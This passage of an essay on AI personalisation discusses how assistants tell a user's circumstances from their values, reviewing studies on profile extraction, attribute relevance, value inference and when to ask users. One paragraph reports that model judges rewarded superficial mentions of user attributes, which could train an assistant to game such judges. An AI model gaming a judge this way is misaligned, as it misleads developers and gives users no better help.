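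Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to the two-place model. Under it, Claude should attend to a person's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata", the unstated standards a response should meet. For example, a programmer probably wants to keep using the same programming language. This category mixes context with value, since the programmer may love the language or may use it only because an employer requires it. The constitution also uses reflective endorsement, but more narrowly than the endorsement test does. A user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, as someone might who wants working code but doesn't want to learn to write it.

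To apply any of these rules over months, an assistant needs a record of why an attribute matters, and memory systems commonly lack one. They condense past conversations into a lasting profile. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define a user attribute as stable, long-term and independent of context. A profile of such attributes has no natural place for "is short of money until March". The system must either leave that out or record it as a permanent trait, such as "is frugal", which makes a circumstance look like a value.

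### Errors in building the profile

To see how well models build profiles, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B extract attributes from synthetic conversations and from real ones in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Three annotators judged 1,983 attributes of 77 users. Real conversations were harder, and annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes drawn from them.

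GPT-5.4 classified 1,225 uncertain cases by cause. In 54% of them, the extractor had overgeneralised, for example by recording that a user "is learning French" after one request for a translation. In 20%, the visible conversation did not support the attribute at all. In another 16%, the extractor had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user, for example by recording that a user had five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter mentioned it. The same mistake could lead an assistant to leave pork out of a user's own dinners for months after they asked for a halal menu for a visiting friend.

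An extractor that overgeneralises has skipped the persistence test. One request shows what the user wanted on one occasion, but the extractor records that they would want it on others. No later test can correct this error, because testing whether learning French is an end or a means for the user already assumes that they are learning French.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, RoBERTa, on the annotators' judgements as a second check, and it caught 93% of the problematic attributes. About 41% of the attributes it flagged were fine, but a false alarm does little harm if the system only rereads the conversation. In a trial with 250 attributes, revising the flagged ones raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

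The annotators agreed only modestly with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They were also judging strangers from their chat logs. A user could easily say whether they are learning French, so a system that shows people their profiles can get better evidence than the study had.

### Choosing which attributes to use

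The next step is to decide which stored attributes should affect a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues gave three people and five models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) 3,969 pairs of an attribute and a request, and asked them to judge whether the attribute was relevant to the request. Each person marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%.

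The models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.60) more than the people did (0.43), and much more than they agreed with the people (0.30). A developer who uses one model to check another's choices could therefore miss mistakes that both make. Searching for attributes that resemble the request in wording or meaning did even worse, which isn't surprising, since a request for a birthday restaurant may share no words with "has a peanut allergy".

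Training on human judgements reduced the overselection. Before this training, Qwen3-4B treated "the user is creative" as relevant to its answer to a simple factual question. Afterwards, its reasoning was that a basic definition should be the same for everyone. The share of its selections that people agreed with rose from 27% to 61%.

The trained model also missed more of the attributes that mattered, finding 67% of them compared with 94% before training. Whether this is an improvement depends on which attributes it misses. Forgetting that a user is creative does little harm, but if the assistant forgets Yusuf's diet, he may be served pork. The study's scores count these two omissions equally.

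Choosing the right attributes doesn't guarantee a better answer. When Zhang and colleagues gave the five models only attributes that most annotators considered relevant, people still rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than generic ones. Some responses mentioned the attribute in an opening such as "Given your interest in machine learning" but otherwise changed little. These openings made almost no difference to people's ratings, but several of the open-weight models, when acting as judges, rated responses with them higher. A developer who trained an assistant with those judges would probably teach it to mention Yusuf's religion more often, whether or not that improved its dinner suggestions.

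### Inferring values from conversation

An assistant could also try to infer the user's values directly. Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat with a bot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a curious friend. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each over about 24 days. A language model then used the chats to predict each participant's answers to Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire, and the researchers compared these predictions with the participant's actual answers.

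On a scale from 1 to 6, the two sets of answers matched exactly 30% of the time and were within one point of each other 64% of the time. Two rolls of a die would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the 64% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. Agreement was best for humility and achievement, and poor for wealth, social image and national security.

The model tended to overestimate self-direction (choosing one's own thoughts and actions) and to underestimate tradition. One possible reason is that people talk about decisions they are making and seldom mention customs they take for granted. Yusuf has never seriously thought of giving up halal, so he might not mention it in a month of friendly chat. An assistant with the same bias would be prone to treat his diet as context. The participants were mostly students and young professionals with an average age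 of 23, so the bias could differ among older or more religious users.

One of the errors shows how an assistant can confuse context with value. A participant had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab. The model treated this as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy and rated that value 2 out of 6 for him, though he had rated it 5. But someone who wants to be wealthy may still have to eat cheaply.

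Another participant had never discussed national security, and the model again answered 2 where he had answered 5, treating his silence as a lack of interest. When he read the model's explanation, that he didn't think about national security, he began to agree with it.

The questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. The 20 participants chose between a chart based on their own answers and one based on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart based on their own answers, and five preferred the model's. One of the five then realised that she had misread some questions. Another participant rated caring for nature at 5, while the model rated it at 2. She saw some merit in the model's rating, because she cared about nature but did little for it. Someone relying on a record of her behaviour would miss that value, for the same reason that they might misjudge a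 gym member who never goes.

### Separating a value from what comes with it

People's choices often have several features that go together. Someone may always pick doctors who take time to explain things, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that looks for another doctor has to decide which feature mattered. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, turned this problem into an experiment with two stages:

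1. The model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers an option with value v₁ and surface feature s₁ to an option with v₂ and s₂. For example, the user always picks an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that corrects past errors and writes informally.
2. The pairs then swap. The model has to predict whether the user would choose v₁ with s₂ or v₂ with s₁, so it can follow the value or the surface feature, but not both.

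The models predicted that the user would follow the value in only 30% of cases. The nine models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and 4o mini, GPT-4.1 in three sizes, and Llama 3 in two sizes. Their scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models generally did slightly worse than smaller ones. All nine have newer successors, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to how current assistants would do.

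The value and the surface feature explain the user's first-stage choices equally well, so the 70% of predictions that followed the surface feature can't be called wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity when the environment never changes. Showing a model 40 examples instead of 5 therefore shouldn't help, and it didn't. A model with no other assumptions would follow the surface feature 50% of the time, so the result shows that these models are biased toward predicting that people care more about the surface feature.

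That assumption was hard to remove. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to follow the underlying value, the average rose only to 33%. Having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they kept returning to the surface features. But the models did well when told which values the options expressed, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in identifying the value behind the choices.

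For an assistant, the practical answer is to look for a choice that separates the two features, or to ask the user.

People are better at telling values from surface features, though not reliably so. Given definitions of both, crowdworkers rated pairs such as formal and informal address on a scale from deep value to shallow preference. Their ratings, excluding those at the midpoint, matched the researchers' classification 70% of the time. Agreement rose to 90% when the analysis included only the shallow preferences that the researchers kept for the benchmark. But the researchers had chosen these partly by using the same ratings, so the higher figure overstates agreement.

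The distinction those crowdworkers drew also differs from the one between context and value, because even a mere taste, such as liking formal address, can be part of how a user judges a reply.

### Values, demographics and personas

Using demographics avoids having to infer values. For example, an assistant might guess from a user's name and country that he is Muslim, and then guess what he eats. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested how much such information helps, using 152 real value profiles and invented dilemmas, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the correlation between the ranking of values by importance in a response and the ranking in the user's profile, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

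| What the model received | Correlation with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 |
| The two values most relevant to the dilemma, with a note of any to play down | 0.37 |
| The same instructions, plus training on individual values | 0.52 |

Demographics made almost no difference, and the pattern was the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Giving the model a few relevant values worked better than giving it all 19, which fits the role test's focus on a particular request. The method worked least well for users who put power, status or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect these values conflict with the models' cautious and sociable defaults.

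The comparison somewhat favours value profiles, because GPT-4o mini scored the responses for the same values the instructions named. Human readers saw a smaller effect, rating the two chosen values only 0.19 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6 in responses that used this method without extra training. The study measured whether a response expressed the user's values, which is different from whether it gave good advice.

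Country cues can also lead a model to stereotype. In "Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" (2024), Durmus and colleagues prompted an Anthropic model to answer as people in a particular country would. Its answers moved closer to that country's survey results but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Even accurate national averages would be a poor basis for judging one person.

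Personas built from an individual's own data do better. Yun and colleagues showed participants answers that a model had written in their name and asked how much each sounded like them, from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"). Answers based on their chats scored 77%, and those based only on their 19 survey scores got 73%. Answers based on random values still scored 51%, partly because some were agreeable and general enough to suit anyone. A user may therefore accept an assistant's description of them only because it sounds nice.

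### Asking the user

Given these errors, asking looks attractive. Suppose Owen always books trains and wants help planning a trip to Milan. He may be afraid of flying, worried about the climate or fond of looking out of the window. Each test suggests a different question:

| Test | Question for Owen | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | "If a flight cost the same and got you there sooner, would you still take the train?" | He may predict his own choice badly |
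| Endorsement | "Does your reason for avoiding flights depend on any facts you'd like me to check?" | A "no" may only mean that he is busy |
| Origin | "How did you come to travel by train?" | His reason may have changed since |
| Role | "Would a coach do just as well?" | He may dislike this coach company |

The simplest question the assistant can ask is "Shall I include flights, or leave them out?" Owen can answer in two words without revealing whether he has panic attacks, and the answer is enough to plan the trip. But the question covers only flights. If he does have panic attacks, a small sleeper compartment on the night train might be as bad as a plane, and the assistant would know this only if it had asked why. A sensible compromise is to ask whether to include flights and let him add a reason if he wants to.

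In "Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models" (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 question people about what they wanted, for instance in articles to read. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves, and people reported that answering took less effort. The questions also raised considerations they hadn't thought of. That helps if Owen has forgotten that he needs to carry a cello, but a question can also suggest a concern the person didn't have. If the assistant asks whether he worries about emissions, he may say yes because it seems the decent answer.

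The assistant should therefore ask the user before revealing its guess, as the choice blindness experiments also suggest. Yun and colleagues suggest having users state their view before they see the system's. They also suggest showing the reasons for and against each inference, along with the messages it is based on.

An assistant can ask only a limited number of questions without burdening the user. Yun and colleagues' participants took about 20 minutes to complete Schwartz's questionnaire, and applying all four tests to 30 attributes, with one question per test, would take 120 questions. Most of the answers would never affect a request. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in 25% of the messages that sought personal advice, so even for these requests the assistant usually doesn't need to decide whether an attribute is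 context or value.

A file of a user's answers is also more sensitive than a record of the purchases they explain. In Yun and colleagues' study, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies building profiles of people's values, although 14 said they hadn't felt uneasy seeing their own chats analysed. Such files also hold information about other people. One participant had told Day about her mother's politics without her mother's agreement. If Yusuf explains that his parents would never speak to him again for eating pork, he reveals something about them that the assistant doesn't need to plan a week of dinners. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that a profile that helps an assistant give fitting advice would also help someone else write messages to persuade the same user.

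### A rule for when to ask

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely each verdict is and how much each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the attribute is a value in this request. Let A be the cost of treating a value as context, B the cost of treating context as a value, and Q the cost of asking. If the user's answer settles the matter, the expected costs are:

- Treat it as context: p × A
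- Treat it as a value: (1 − p) × B
- Ask: Q

The assistant should take the cheapest option. If it can't ask, it should treat the attribute as a value when p is greater than B / (A + B). If it can ask, it should do so when

Q / A < p < 1 − Q / B

The assistant should treat the attribute as context below that range and as a value above it. If the loss from asking exceeds AB / (A + B), the range is empty and the assistant should never ask.

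We can work this out for two attributes by taking the nuisance of answering one question as one unit, so Q = 1. Yusuf wants a week of dinners, and the assistant has seen him order halal chicken several times. If the diet is a value, a plan with non-halal meat would be a serious failure, so A = 50. If it is only context, a halal plan would make him overpay for chicken by a pound or two, so B = 2. From his orders, the assistant estimates that p = 0.9.

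The other user is the care worker, a month after her inheritance. If her thrift is a value and the assistant suggests a plan with fish and good cheese, the plan will irritate her, but she can ignore it, so A = 4. If her thrift is context and the assistant suggests another week of lentils she no longer needs, she may not realise what it left out, so B = 10. She has said little about waste, so the assistant estimates p = 0.4.

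| | Yusuf's halal diet | The care worker's thrift |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as context | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| Treat as a value | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Range of p in which to ask | 2% to 50% | 25% to 90% |
| Cheapest option | Treat as a value | Ask |

The assistant should keep Yusuf's dinners halal without asking. Its estimate of p can be quite wrong without changing that verdict, which is the same anywhere above 50%. If it had no chance to ask, it should treat the diet as a value even if p were 5%, since the threshold is then 2 / 52, or about 4%. For the care worker's thrift, the assistant should ask over a much wider range of p, because both mistakes do a fair amount of harm and neither verdict is clearly safer.

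These figures are calculated as if answers were always right. If the care worker's answer would be wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.1 × (1.6 + 6), or 1.76. This is slightly more than the 1.6 from treating her thrift as context, so the assistant should suggest the fish without asking. But if one answer will guide ten weekly plans, the expected loss is 8.6 from asking and 16 from treating her thrift as context, so asking is worthwhile again. The assistant might do better than either option by including one fish dinner in an otherwise cheap plan and seeing whether she keeps it.

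The hardest number to get is p. A model's stated confidence is usable only if someone has checked it against users' answers. In one example from Yun and colleagues, the model was 95% confident that a participant cared very much about avoiding shame and rated this 6 out of 6, but the participant had rated it 3. A developer could collect all the attributes for which a model's stated confidence that they are values is 90%, then check how often users agree. If users agree only 60% of the time, the assistant should use 0.6 for p.

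The developer also has to decide which test p refers to. Yusuf's diet is very likely a value by the persistence test and very likely context by the origin test, so averaging the two probabilities would give a number near 50% that is wrong for both tests. For a week of dinners, the role test gives the relevant probability, because the losses in the table depend on what he wants from those dinners.

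The rule doesn't account for harm, so the assistant should reject unsafe responses before applying it. Otherwise, a high p would lead the assistant to plan dinners around Ellie's food restriction, and asking her might raise p further.
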